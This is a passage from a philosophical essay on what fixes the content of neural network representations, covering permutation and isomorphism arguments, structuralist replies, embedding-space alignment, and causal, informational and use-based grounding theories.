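Sider adapts one reply from Jonathan Schaffer, which is that such rivals change the subject. If we ask what scientists should aim for, being told what they "shmould" aim for does not answer our question. Sider thinks that every defence must eventually say this, but that it is not enough when the choice between two meanings looks arbitrary. For example, English usage may settle that an appletini is a martini. But we could have used "martini" more strictly and the word would still have served its purpose, so whether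 an appletini is a martini does not seem to be an objective question.

Sider therefore proposes that a sentence is not objective if its truth value would differ under another meaning that could do the same job and is equally natural. Clear cases of objectivity still count as objective on this proposal. Suppose the only lithium on Mars is a single atom, and define "lithium-minus" to cover all lithium except that atom. "There is lithium on Mars" would be false if "lithium" meant lithium-minus, but it is still objectively true because lithium-minus is much less natural than lithium. We can extend this answer to proxy-reference, which is less natural than reference because its definition adds an arbitrary mapping.

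A critic can respond by defining a rival to naturalness that reverses the verdict. Sider expects this response and argues that a realist needs a position that lets her reasonably resist the challenge, but need not persuade someone who rejects naturalness from the start.

That is a reasonable defence, but Putnam and Dasgupta ask different questions. Putnam asks whether anything makes "London" refer to London rather than Everest. If a constraint does so, the existence of proxy-reference does not change that. Dasgupta asks why we should care about the relation the constraint picks out, and repeating that the constraint picks it out does not answer him.

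It is less clear that only primitive normativity could answer him. Someone who asks for a ticket to London wants to arrive in London. To use the fact that "London" proxy-refers to Everest, she would have to reverse the mapping, and she would then be relying on reference again. Her preference for reference therefore has an ordinary practical explanation. Sider reports that Dasgupta was content to explain the value of natural terms by facts about human beings, and denied only that a realist could do so, because a realist wants that value to be objective. Anyone who doesn't need this kind of objectivity can accept the practical explanation.

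### Applying the distinction to networks

None of these arguments is about neural networks, so applying them here is an inference. Putnam's reply depends on the constraint being a sentence in the language whose reference is in question. A researcher's statement about a network is not such a sentence. Suppose she proposes that a vector represents Lima because the city had a certain role in producing the training text. Her proposal is an English statement about the network's history, and it can be true even if the network doesn't contain or accept any such statement.

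A critic can still ask what the researcher's own words "Lima" and "producing" refer to, but this gives no special reason to doubt interpretations of networks. The same question arises for the critic's rival hypothesis, that the vector represents a number, and for every statement in chemistry.

So Putnam's reply does not rule out causal history, use by later processing or naturalness as a tie-breaker, but we still need a reason to choose one. A researcher could stipulate that a vector "represents" a quantity when a linear probe recovers it with an R² above 0.9, and facts about the network would then determine which vectors qualify. However, the numbers we paired with places earlier would also qualify, since they give the same probe scores. The stipulation also would not show that the relation deserves to be called representation, since, as Sider recalls from Lewis, a thing does not gain a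 property by being given a name that suggests it.

Suppose we ask a language model what one of its vectors stands for, and it answers, "This vector stands for Lima". If we give the words their public English meanings, the sentence has a definite content but may be false. Its truth depends on facts about the vector, which the model does not create by producing the sentence.

If we instead interpret the model's words through the internal states that produce them, a single permutation can reinterpret the words and the vectors together. Suppose we reassign the vector from Lima to a number, let the model's word "Lima" refer to the same number, and apply the same permutation to the relation expressed by "stands for". The model's statement that the vector stands for Lima is still true, so its agreement with the vector gives no reason to prefer the city to the number. Training the model to add that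 its vectors stand for whatever caused them would not help, because that sentence is *C*-theory, and what matters is whether an assignment of targets conforms to *C*.

Lewis anticipated part of this difficulty. He would have preferred to start with the content of people's thoughts and then explain the meaning of their words, but he expected that this would only move Putnam's problem from words to thoughts. Likewise, using a network's activations to interpret its words, or its words to interpret its activations, does not by itself solve the problem.

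A model's statements may still be useful evidence. Suppose researchers have established the role of an internal state by other means. If they change that state and the model's reports change accordingly, they can treat the reports somewhat like readings from a calibrated instrument. The calibration would rest on the outside evidence and might not extend to untested states.

In 1997, van Fraassen imagined a distant planet where crystals turn within days into living creatures that seem to speak fluent German and to hold a complete theory of the world. The resemblance to German gives us a first hypothesis about what they mean, which we may later reject, but the creatures have no past behaviour or needs that could help us test it. A language model's fluent English also suggests a first hypothesis about its internal states, and researchers can use the model's training history to test it.

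## The view that structure suffices when relations are restricted

Newman's objection depends on letting any set of pairs count as a relation. Defenders of structural representation (structuralists) reply that researchers comparing a network with the world need not allow this. They can choose a relation among the vectors, such as distance in activation space, and a relation among the targets, such as distance in kilometres, before checking whether the two match. Most ways of pairing vectors with targets will then fail. If the domain has enough detail, only one may succeed, and structuralists say that this pairing shows what each vector represents.

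### Counting the pairings that fit

Once we have chosen the relations, if any pairing fits, the number that fit equals the number of automorphisms of the set of vectors. This is why the rectangle of cities allowed four pairings and the irregular figure only one. Suppose *g* pairs the vectors with the targets and preserves every distance. If a pairing *h* also does so, then following *g* from a vector to a target and then *h* backwards to a vector preserves distances, so it is an automorphism. Each choice of *h* gives a different automorphism. Conversely, any automorphism followed by *g* is a pairing that fits.

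The reasoning we used for the irregular figure works for any set of three or more vectors in which no two pairs are the same distance apart. A hundred vectors, for example, have 4,950 distances between them and more than 10¹⁵⁷ possible pairings with a hundred targets. If all the distances differ, at most one of those pairings preserves them.

Real matches are only approximate, so we need a measure of how badly a pairing fits. If π pairs vector *x*ᵢ with target *y*π(ᵢ), *d* is the distance between vectors and δ is the distance between targets, one such measure is

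*E*(π) = Σ (*d*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) − δ(*y*π(ᵢ), *y*π(ⱼ)))²

where the sum covers every pair of vectors. A perfect match scores zero. With noisy data, a wrong pairing can score better than the right one, especially if it only exchanges items that have nearly the same distances to everything else. Exchanging "violet" and "purple" would hardly change the score, while exchanging "violet" and "yellow" would change it a lot.

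The result also depends on which distance we choose. Stine and Deitrick (2025), in *The Differential Meaning of Models*, sum up their view of computational meaning as "the shape is the meaning", but they define that shape relative to a measure of distance. Among the vectors (1, 0), (3, 0) and (1, 1), the nearest to (1, 0) in Euclidean distance is (1, 1). In cosine distance, which compares the directions of vectors and ignores their lengths, the nearest is (3, 0). A complete description of the vectors' structure therefore has to specify the distance measure.

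### Carnap and Isaac on which relations count

The idea of restricting relations is as old as the objection. In *The Logical Structure of the World* (1928), Rudolf Carnap tried to describe the objects of science by their structure alone, and he answered a difficulty like Newman's by admitting only "founded" relations. Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, explains these as natural relations that we can experience and that are the same in the world as in our experience of it. A list of pairs drawn up to match a structure would not qualify.

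This answer prevents triviality, but anyone who knows that a relation is founded knows more than structure. Isaac finds the same concession in Russell's letter to Newman, where Russell offered "co-punctuality" (roughly, overlapping at a common point) as a relation we can perceive directly. He thinks Russell and Carnap both gave up the claim that we know only structure. Researchers who study networks can accept this concession, because they already know what kilometres are. They need structure only to work out which part of the world a vector represents.

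Isaac wants to keep the claim that a representation conveys only structure. He argues that the charge of triviality rests on confusing a proof that two mathematical models are isomorphic with an explanation of how one thing represents another. Even in mathematics, we have to specify the relations before we compare two structures. There are as many rational numbers as natural numbers, so we could define a new order on the rationals that copies the order of the naturals. This would not show that the two have the same order, because the question was about the usual order of the rationals, in which there is always another number between any two. A pushed-forward relation changes the question in the same way.

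Isaac also wants an explanation of how one thing represents another to include a reason to expect the match, such as a mechanism that produces it. His example is David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's research on the visual cortex of cats. They knew that nerve cells connect the retina to the cortex in an orderly way, so they assumed that cells in the cortex mirrored something in the visual scene, but they did not know what. Spots of light and dark had no effect on the cells they recorded. Then someone pushed a slide too far into the projector, which moved a line across the cat's field of view, and a cell fired. The cells turned out to respond to edges moving at particular orientations. Hubel and Wiesel had to find a relation among the features of the scene that affected the cortex through the eye, rather than invent one to suit the cells.

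This is a good account of how to investigate a representation, but it relies heavily on the cat's eye to link the cells to what the cat is looking at. The string quartet from our earlier example is not a candidate for what the cells represent because no quartet was in front of the cat, whatever the form of the relations among its members.

Isaac adds that the relations we admit need no special metaphysical status. Our methods and the available mathematics limit the choice in science, while physiology and evolution limit it in perception. For a network, the limits could come from the researcher's methods or from the network's training. The researcher's methods determine which hypotheses she will consider, but they can't explain why a vector represents Lima when nobody is studying that vector.

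### Søgaard on language models

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, applies structuralism to language models. He distinguishes inferential semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text (buying a car implies buying a vehicle), from referential semantics, which relates words to the world or to some representation of it. He thinks most critics would grant that language models have inferential semantics, and argues that their internal structure can give them referential semantics too. He calls this structure a world model. It is a graph of concepts that must cover a sizeable share of everyday ideas and include some relations that people recognise, such as distance in space or being a kind of something. He gives no exact threshold for coverage, but he uses the coverage requirement to explain why a water clock does not understand time.

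He had earlier illustrated the idea with a thought experiment about a radio tuned to a talk channel and equipped with a language model and a single-pixel camera. The words the radio receives are unrelated to what the camera registers at the time. The language model learns from context that people use "violet" and "purple" in similar ways, and "yellow" and "turquoise" in slightly different ones. Eventually its arrangement of colour words matches the camera's arrangement of colours. The radio can then match each word to its colour by finding the pairing that fits, unless the colour terms all lie at equal distances on a sphere.

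That exception is too narrow. Four colour terms at the corners of a rectangle are not all equally far apart, but they still allow four pairings. The radio needs an arrangement with no nontrivial automorphisms.

It also needs the camera. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, reject Søgaard's conclusion and describe his claim as one about machines aided by sensors. Coloured light causes the camera's states, so when the radio pairs a word with one of those states, the word gains a connection to the colour that the match alone did not provide.

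In a footnote to the 2025 paper, Søgaard gives three reasons why Newman's objection does not apply. The first is that the metric is fixed, because cosine distance determines how similar two vectors are. But this fixes only the relation among the vectors, and the permutation argument changes the relation among the targets. The second is that the match is at best a homomorphism. This doesn't help, because homomorphisms are easier to find than isomorphisms, and Johnson's uniqueness problem arises for them too.

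A third and better reason is Søgaard's point that the relations in a world model are interpretable by definition. If only relations such as distance in space or time count, the contrived rivals are ruled out. But "interpretable" here means recognisable to people, and this doesn't explain why a network's vectors should be about the relations that people happen to recognise.

### Meaning without reference

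Another option is to drop the requirement that structure determine reference. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that meaning comes from conceptual role, which consists of relations among a system's internal states. They point out that "justice" is meaningful although it has no obvious referent. A postage stamp could be a barcode, a pheromone used by intelligent ants, or something larger than a house. It would be a stamp because of its connection with payment, letters and delivery. On this view, a language model that has learned those connections has learned part of what "postage stamp" means. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's conceptual role.

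Permuting the targets does not change meaning in this sense, so the permutation argument does not count against the main claim. It does count against the further claim that you can determine what concepts refer to if you have the right relations between them. If all those relations are internal, other assignments of referents will fit them equally well.

Internal roles can also fail to determine what a symbol means. Piantadosi and Hill say that a symbol means "and" only if it combines in the right way with the symbols for true and false. Suppose a network has two values, 1 and 0, and an operation that gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. The operation is "and" if 1 stands for true, but it is "or" if 1 stands for false, because it then gives false only when both inputs are false. Adding an operation for "not" does not help, because it exchanges the two values on either reading. To tell "and"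 from "or", we need something that distinguishes true from false, such as how the network's outputs depend on the two values.

### Matching two spaces without knowing the pairs

Researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries from word vectors in two languages without using any translations. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if language models had learned only how expressions relate to one another, so they must have learned something referential as well. Piantadosi and Hill cite the same kind of result in support of conceptual role. Their interpretation is safer, because if words relate to each other in similar ways in English and Danish, a search for the best-fitting pairing could succeed even if neither set of vectors referred to anything.

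These experiments are still the best evidence structuralists have, because nobody supplies the pairing. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe learned from place names that they had already matched with coordinates. The equivalent for two languages is Procrustes analysis, which requires a dictionary. We put the vectors for some English words in the columns of a table *X*, and the vectors for their Danish translations in the same columns of a table *Z*. We then find the rotation or reflection *R* that minimises

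‖*RX* − *Z*‖², subject to *R*ᵀ*R* = *I*.

This problem has an exact solution, *R* = *UV*ᵀ, where *U*Σ*V*ᵀ is the singular value decomposition of *ZX*ᵀ, a standard way of factoring a table of numbers. Without a dictionary, we do not know which columns belong together, so we also have to find a reordering *P* of the columns of *Z*:

minimise ‖*RX* − *ZP*‖² over both *R* and *P*.

If we knew *P*, we could calculate *R*, and if we knew *R*, we could estimate *P* by pairing each mapped English vector with the nearest Danish one. We can start from a guess and alternate between these two steps until the answer stops changing. A bad guess can lead to a stable but wrong answer. One way to find a better guess is adversarial training, in which one network adjusts the mapping while another is trained to distinguish mapped vectors from real Danish ones. We need a dictionary only to check the result.

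Piantadosi and Hill report that this kind of alignment translates effectively between languages. In earlier work, Søgaard reported that its precision over a full vocabulary was often above 85%. The method relies on the two spaces having similar shapes, which may not hold for dissimilar languages. Alignment can be hard even within a single language, which is the subject of a 2018 paper Søgaard co-wrote, *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?* ("embeddings" are vectors that stand for words or longer texts). A test of structure alone must exclude other clues, since numerals or words with the same spelling in both languages can be enough to align two spaces.

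More recent work applies the approach to different models instead of different languages. As evidence for shared geometry, Søgaard cites *Harnessing the universal geometry of embeddings* (Jha and colleagues, 2025). The paper introduced vec2vec, a method for translating between the embedding spaces of different text models without paired examples.

Matching words with images would bring us closer to the things words refer to. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained on English text and a separate collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, could not learn what words mean. Søgaard responded with an experiment on BERT and ResNet152, a network trained on photographs. He used a few known pairs to fit a linear map from image vectors to word vectors, then tested it on new images. The right word was among the nearest 100 of 79,059 candidates about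 68% of the time, compared with 0.13% for random guessing. The two spaces must have similar shapes for a few pairs to be enough, but the experiment does not show that the pairs could have been found from structure alone.

Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*, also used known pairs, about 950 of them, to fit maps between 14 language models and brain scans of people reading or listening to stories. At best, the correct word was among the ten nearest candidates about 25% of the time. For the Harry Potter text, which has 1,291 different words, chance would give less than 1%, and static word vectors gave 6.4%. Li and colleagues count a word as correctly decoded if it is among the nearest five or ten, because a word's closest neighbours tend to be synonyms or other forms of the same word. Swapping such words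 also worsens an approximate match the least.

Li and colleagues argue that Newman's objection does not apply to their result, because they compare one specific relation, being nearest neighbours, on both sides. They are right that this makes the match non-trivial. They also credit Carnap with the idea that structural similarity can ground content if the system uses the distances. This is a further condition, different from foundedness as Isaac describes it.

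### What a match between two spaces leaves open

When a search finds the right translations without being given any pairs, its success is evidence that the two spaces are nearly free of automorphisms and near-automorphisms, at least for the words it gets right. If the spaces had many such symmetries, many pairings would fit about equally well, and the search would be unlikely to find the one in the dictionary. Its success also shows that the match is not trivial, since nobody could have tailored the relations to a pairing they did not yet have.

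However, both sides of the match consist of vehicles. Suppose the search pairs the English vector for "dog" with the Danish vector for "hund". We can interpret both vectors as representing the number 7 instead of dogs, and every other pair as representing a different number. The two spaces still match as well as before, so their match cannot show that either vector represents dogs. Matching is also symmetric, whereas representation usually is not. The English and Danish vectors match each other, but neither set represents the other.

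Søgaard can reply that this asks too much. He says we generally have no direct access to things in the world, only to representations of them. He calls a word's relation to such a representation weak reference, and its relation to the world in itself strong reference. He claims empirical support only for weak reference in language models. If people also reach the world only through their perceptions, a model whose vectors align with those perceptions may not have much worse access to the world than we do.

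This is a fair answer to a critic who expects language models to do better than people. But weak reference connects a word to the world only if what the word is matched with already represents something. A camera's states carry information about colour because light affects them, whether or not anyone compares them with words. Two language models that match only each other have no such connection, so the match does not connect their words to the world.

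Structuralists can also make the weaker claim that if a few vectors get their targets in some other way, structure can determine the rest. In the rectangle, pairing one vector with its city settled the other three pairings. On a flat map, the distances from three places that do not lie on a line fix the position of every other place. Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that language models need only a few examples of grounding to align their structure with that of a real domain.

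Søgaard's position is close to this one. He concludes that reference in language models depends on external causes as well as internal structure, and that the balance varies from word to word. Colour words have a rich pattern of similarities, so he thinks structure fixes their reference. For proper names, he thinks chains of communication matter more, in which people pick up a name from others who already use it.

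## Causal and informational grounding in training data

A photograph of one identical twin resembles both twins equally, but it is a photograph of the twin who stood in front of the camera. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use this example to show what causal theories of representation can explain. On these theories, a representation is about the thing that produced it, but not about something else with the same structure that played no part in producing it. For a neural network, most of the causal history of its representations lies in the training data.

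### Causal and informational theories

The simplest causal theory, that a state represents whatever causes it, includes too many causes in what the state represents. A mule painted to look like a zebra can make someone think of a zebra, but the thought is not about mules. The philosopher Dennis Stampe proposed that a state represents what it causally correlates with under optimal conditions. Jerry Fodor instead appealed to what he called asymmetric dependence. Painted mules cause zebra thoughts only because zebras do, whereas zebras would still cause zebra thoughts if painted mules did not. Fodor took the connection that does not depend on the other to fix the content.

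Informational theories replace causes with probabilities. For Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that *p* if the probability of *p*, given the state and certain background conditions, is 1. Other theories require only that the state make *p* more probable. The weaker requirement suits networks better, since probes recover quantities such as latitude only approximately.

A state can also carry information about something that did not cause it. In Stampe's example, a fall in air pressure causes both a barometer's reading and the storm that follows, so the reading carries information about the storm although neither causes the other.

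Under Dretske's definition, no state can carry false information, so he needed another way to allow for mistakes. He proposed that a state represents what it carried information about by the end of a learning period, after which it can occur in the wrong circumstances. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, report broad agreement that causal or informational relations must be combined with a history of learning or selection, which gives a state a function it can fail to perform.

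### Two valleys with the same map

Suppose two valleys on different continents each contain four towns called Ash, Birch, Cedar and Dene, in the same irregular arrangement as the four cities described earlier. Drivers in both valleys log the distances they travel, and by coincidence the two sets of logs are identical. We train one network on the first valley's logs and another on the second's. If both networks start with the same weights and receive the text in the same order, they end with the same weights.

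The vectors in each network match both valleys perfectly, so we cannot determine from structure alone which valley either network represents, but we can determine it from causal history. If Cedar in the first valley had stood a kilometre further west, the first network's training data would have been different, and so would its vectors. Moving Cedar in the second valley would not have changed the first network.

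An informational theory gives the same answer. Suppose that, before we see any logs, each valley is equally likely to have any of eight layouts, and the layout of one tells us nothing about the layout of the other. If the logs are always accurate and the first network's vectors match layout *k*, then

P(first valley has layout *k* | vectors match *k*) = 1

P(second valley has layout *k* | vectors match *k*) = 1/8.

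The vectors carry three bits (log₂ 8) of information about the first valley and none about the second. The second valley has layout *k*, but the vectors are no evidence of this.

The two theories give different results if planners built the second valley's towns as a copy of those in the first. Both probabilities are then 1, so an informational theory no longer excludes the second valley. A theory that requires the target to be a cause of the vectors still excludes it, but needs another way to explain how a barometer can represent a storm.

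It may seem strange that identical networks could represent different places. Søgaard makes a related objection to the view that only models trained on human feedback can refer to things. If a model was already optimal before that training, the training would leave it unchanged, so on this view two identical models would differ in whether they refer. He thinks this leads to absurd results, because people often copy and back up models.

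The result for the two valleys is easier to accept, because both networks represent something and differ only in which valley they represent. Two indistinguishable photographs can likewise show different twins. Copying isn't a problem here either, since a copy of the first network inherits its connection to the first valley. But which valley a network represents can't be determined from the weights, so anyone who wanted to know would have to find out where its training data came from.

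### The octopus

Language models usually learn from more complicated data than drivers' logs, and many critics doubt that text can connect a model to the world at all. In 2020, Bender and Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. Its replies may be convincing, but Bender and Koller argue that the octopus doesn't know what they mean, because it has no way to connect the signal "coconut" with coconuts.

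Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when an islander asked about something new, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt this, since language models often answer such questions plausibly. They therefore consider a version in which the islanders never notice that the octopus is answering. This removes the failure in performance but leaves the question of meaning.

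A causal theorist can reply that the octopus is connected to coconuts because coconuts affected the islanders, who sent signals about them, and those signals shaped the octopus's internal states. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a similar chain from cats to text about cats, and then to a language model's activations. They have no firm view about whether the octopus represents the catapult, but they think it carries information about the catapult, and that a sufficiently capable octopus could form hypotheses about what kind of world would produce the messages.

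Goldstein and Levinstein support the last point with a 2024 experiment by Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on sequences generated by processes with hidden states. The networks' activations formed a geometric pattern that matched the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states. So a network can acquire information about a source it never observes directly. However, another process with the same structure would have produced the same statistics. We know which process the activations carry information about because we know which one the experimenters used.

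### The vector grounding problem

The octopus example is part of an older debate about how symbols get their meaning. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether someone who knew no Chinese could learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, since every definition would lead only to more symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models face a similar problem, which they call the vector grounding problem. If a model only turns vectors into other vectors, it is unclear what makes any of them about the world.

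They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. A representation of dogs might be connected to:

- dogs themselves (referential grounding)
- sensory or motor representations, such as an image of a dog (sensorimotor grounding)
- other representations, such as those for "pet" and "furry" (relational grounding)
- another speaker's use of "dog", through the give and take of conversation (communicative grounding)
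- stored facts about dogs (epistemic grounding).

Only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds connect representations to more representations, whose connection to the world still needs explaining. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with this part of the analysis but argues that the problem remains unsolved. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) treats the contrast between referential and relational grounding as the most important one. It is also the one that matters for isomorphism, since an isomorphic rival can match every relation among a model's representations.

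Coelho Mollo and Millière propose that a text-only model can be connected to the world through the people who wrote its training data. They compare this with testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think and talk about it because they learned about it from others, who may have learned the same way. A language model would be one more link in such a chain.

They add that the form of language often reflects what it describes. Caesar's "veni, vidi, vici", for instance, lists events in the order they happened. If people's dealings with the world produce regularities in text, a model that learns them also acquires information about the world.

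Coelho Mollo and Millière do not think this connection is enough by itself. For a model trained only to predict the next token, success depends on the text, not on what the world is like. They think later training, especially on human judgements of whether answers are true, can provide standards of success that depend on the world.

### Borrowing reference from a community

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. A model's inputs are strings of text, but these strings have what Mandelkern and Linzen call "natural histories", which may be enough to connect the model's words to the world.

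Mandelkern and Linzen give the example of Lucy, a speaker who knows the name "Peano" but has never had any direct causal contact with the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Her only belief about him is false. She can still refer to him, because she learned the name from a community that uses it for him. They argue that a language model can belong to such a community too, and that it does not need accurate beliefs about the things its words refer to.

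This directly answers the permutation argument as it applies to a model's words. We can reinterpret "Peano" as a name for the number 7 and adjust everything else to match, but the community's use of the name does not trace back to that number.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that exposure to a community's words is not enough to borrow their reference. According to Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, someone who borrows a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people she learned it from (a deferential intention). If language models have no such intentions, they cannot borrow reference in Kripke's way.

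The objection is serious for Mandelkern and Linzen, but it matters less for activation vectors. A photograph can be of one twin rather than the other without anyone intending it, and a causal theory of what vectors represent need not require an intention either. However, showing that a model's words refer would not show that its vectors do. When a printer prints a sentence about Lima, the word "Lima" refers to the city, but nobody concludes that some state of the printer represents Lima.

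### Images, sensors and action

Training on images or sensor readings seems to offer a more direct connection to the world. When a camera photographs a cat, light from the cat affects the sensor, and the picture can record details that no one would think to write down. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that such data may contain more information about the world, but they deny that it is either necessary or sufficient for referential grounding.

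Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant called a sensorigraph, which records everything a person sees, hears, feels and does. Engineers fit millions of people with the device at birth and train a network to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would connect words with sights, sounds and movements in great detail, but it would still learn from records of other people's contact with the world, just as a language model does. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that sensorigraph recordings, captioned pictures and text all carry information about the world, but in different amounts.

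The example of the two valleys supports this conclusion. If the drivers had fitted cameras to their lorries and the views in both valleys had looked the same, the two networks could still have been identical. We would need to know which valley each network's recordings came from to tell which valley it represented.

Recent models increasingly combine these sources. Coelho Mollo and Millière note in a later blog post that language models have become more multimodal and are more often part of systems that use tools. Goldstein and Levinstein note that vision-language models process words and images in a shared space, where the word "cat" and a picture of a cat can have related representations. They also describe interpretable features that researchers have extracted from the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, some of which are both multilingual and multimodal. A feature of this kind has more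 than one causal route back to its subject. For example, a bridge is a cause of both a person's description of it and a photograph of it, and these reach the model by different paths.

Action adds causal connections from a network to the world. As Goldstein and Levinstein note, a desire for ice cream tends to cause someone to eat ice cream, and some causal theories use this to explain what the desire is about. Suppose a robot in the first valley used its vectors to drive from Ash to Cedar. Its movements would change what its sensors recorded next, and both the movements and the recordings would involve that valley. A model trained only on old logs has no such ongoing contact with the valley, but it still has its past connection to it.

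### Words without their referents

Williams considers the suggestion that a model's internal states correlate with words, which in turn correlate with the things they refer to. He thinks a significant obstacle is that people often use words when their referents aren't nearby, as when they talk about absent friends, past events, possible disasters and fictional detectives. Someone who writes "coconut" may be hardly more likely than any other writer to have a coconut nearby.

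The best reply is that text can carry information about a word's referent without the referent being present each time the word is used. The drivers' logs depend on where Cedar is, even if nobody wrote about Cedar while there. If the town had been somewhere else, the recorded distances would have been different. Similarly, a large body of text can carry information about Lima's location even if most of its authors have never been to Peru. Human thought doesn't require the object to be present either, since people can think about uranium when there is none around them.

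This reply works well for lasting facts about real things, but fiction is harder for it to handle. A model trained on a series of fantasy novels might develop vectors that match the map of an invented kingdom. The novelist's decisions are among the causes of those vectors, but the kingdom is not, because it doesn't exist. If the novelist secretly copied the map from a real county, the vectors also carry information about that county, although readers would not say that the novels are about it. A causal theory must either accept that the vectors represent the county or explain why some sources of a text are not represented by the vectors learned from it.

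### Which link in the chain is the target

The same problem arises for ordinary, truthful text. A town affects its visitors' experiences, which shape their beliefs, then what they write, and finally a model's weights. Each stage can carry information about the others. Why should the model's vectors represent the town rather than people's beliefs about it or the text itself?

Schweizer, in *External Reference and Residual Magic*, raises this problem against Putnam's own account of reference, which relies on our causal contact with things like water. When someone points at water, the causal chain includes the liquid, its shimmering surface, the light it reflects and the images on the retina. It is unclear which of these the pointing picks out. Even if it is the liquid, "water" could cover everything composed mainly of H₂O, only the samples people have encountered, or a mixed group of impure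 liquids. Schweizer concludes that we should give up the idea of reference as a substantive relation that causal facts bring about.

Part of his argument is that a brain cannot select the right causal connections. Lewis's answer to Putnam applies here. If causation constrains reference, the brain does not have to find or understand the causal connection, just as film does not have to identify the twin in front of the camera. But this answer leaves open which link in the causal chain is represented.

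Whether a network represents the world or the content of its sources affects what counts as a mistake. Suppose a surveyor once placed a village ten kilometres too far north, and every later map and guidebook repeated the error. A model trained on these sources has a vector that puts the village in the wrong place. The vector is inaccurate if it represents the village but accurate if it represents the location given in the guidebooks, even though its causal history is the same on both interpretations.

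Fodor's asymmetric dependence test seems to give the wrong answer, favouring text over the village as what the vectors represent. The village affects a text-only model only through text, so breaking the connection between text and vectors would also break the one between the village and the vectors. But the same text would produce the same vectors even if the village had never existed, so the connection with text is more basic.

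One way to avoid this result is to look for a cause that several chains share. Goldstein and Levinstein describe 2025 research on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the same core features were active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese. Such a feature is unlikely to represent a single word, since the three languages use different words for the concept. When a feature also responds to pictures, the obvious candidate for a common cause is the thing that people photographed and wrote about.

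This is good evidence against the narrowest textual interpretations. But a critic can still say that the feature represents "text or pictures of such-and-such a kind", since that mixed category is closer to the model than the village is on every causal chain. We may prefer the village because it is more natural, or because it explains why the model succeeds at something. Either reason adds a condition to the causal theory.

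### Which isomorphic rivals grounding excludes

Causal grounding can rule out the first kind of rival, which relabels the same domain by an automorphism. In the rectangle of cities, the half-turn assigns vector *a* to city C. But if *a* developed from text that used city A's name, and people used that name for A, then *a* is causally linked through the name to A rather than C, so the half-turn assigns it the wrong city.

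A 2022 experiment by Patel and Pavlick shows how a few examples can also ground a model's words for directions. They gave GPT-3 grids of text characters that were all 0s except for a single 1, along with sample answers describing where the 1 was. The model could extend the pattern to new grids and to directions missing from the samples. It could also do this when the experimenters rotated the whole arrangement, so that the answers no longer fitted the ordinary meanings of "left" and "right". The relations among directions were the same in both versions, and the examples determined which version applied.

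Grounding also excludes other domains whose ordinary relations have the same form, provided those domains played no part in producing the data. For example, a network trained on road atlases does not represent colour samples whose differences happen to match the distances between four cities. But the alternatives that worry researchers most usually did help produce the data. Barenholtz's worry concerned places and text about places, which are both part of the causal chain.

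Causal and informational theories differ most over targets whose relations we have pushed forward, such as the numbers we paired with places earlier. Any vector that carries information about Lima's latitude carries the same amount of information about the "latitude" of Lima's number, because the two always have the same value. So if any property counts, an informational theory does not exclude the number, but a causal theory excludes it because the number had no influence on the training data.

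Causal history is less able to rule out proxies that share the target's location. Light from Quine's undetached rabbit parts reaches our eyes whenever light from the rabbit does. Similarly, a visitor who writes about Lima has encountered some of its streets during one stage of the city's existence, and those streets and that stage helped to produce the text just as Lima did.

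## Use by later processing

Theories of use explain what a vector represents by what the system does with it afterwards, whereas causal theories appeal to how it came about. A rat's hippocampus, for example, contains place cells, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots have strong connections, so the connections mirror the layout of the rat's surroundings. In several models of route planning, activity spreads through these cells before the rat moves, and this spread identifies the shortest path to a goal. If the connections matched the layout less closely, the rat would take worse routes. According to theories of use, this is why the cells represent the rat's surroundings rather than some other domain with the same structure.

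### Exploitable correspondences

The philosopher Nicholas Shea developed this idea in a 2014 paper and in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). He holds that a structural correspondence helps give states their content only if the system exploits it. Williams applies this account to language models and divides exploitation into causal sensitivity and success relevance. Causal sensitivity means that later processing responds to the relation among the vehicles. Success relevance means that the system does better at some task when that relation matches the target more closely.

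Shea illustrates causal sensitivity with the colours of neurons. Neurons differ slightly in hue, and we could pair them with nearby objects so that the differences in hue mirror some relation among the objects. But no process in the brain responds to hue, so this match plays no part in what the brain does. Williams illustrates success relevance with a frog in whose brain the distances between patterns of activity happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. The frog's brain may well respond to the distances between its patterns of activity, but the asteroids make no difference to whether the frog catches its food.

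The four cities show how success can single out a target. Suppose a delivery network uses the rectangle of vectors, and a driver in A has to visit the nearer of B and D. The network compares the distance from *a* to *b*, which is 4, with the distance from *a* to *d*, which is 3, and sends the driver to D. If we move *d* until it is 5 from *a*, the network sends the driver to B, a unit further than necessary. This change spoils the match with the four colour samples as much as the match with the cities, so to single out one of them we also have to vary the targets. If a landslide lengthens the road from A to D from 3 units to 6, the network still sends the driver to D, although B is now nearer, whereas repainting the sample paired with *d* doesn't affect the deliveries.

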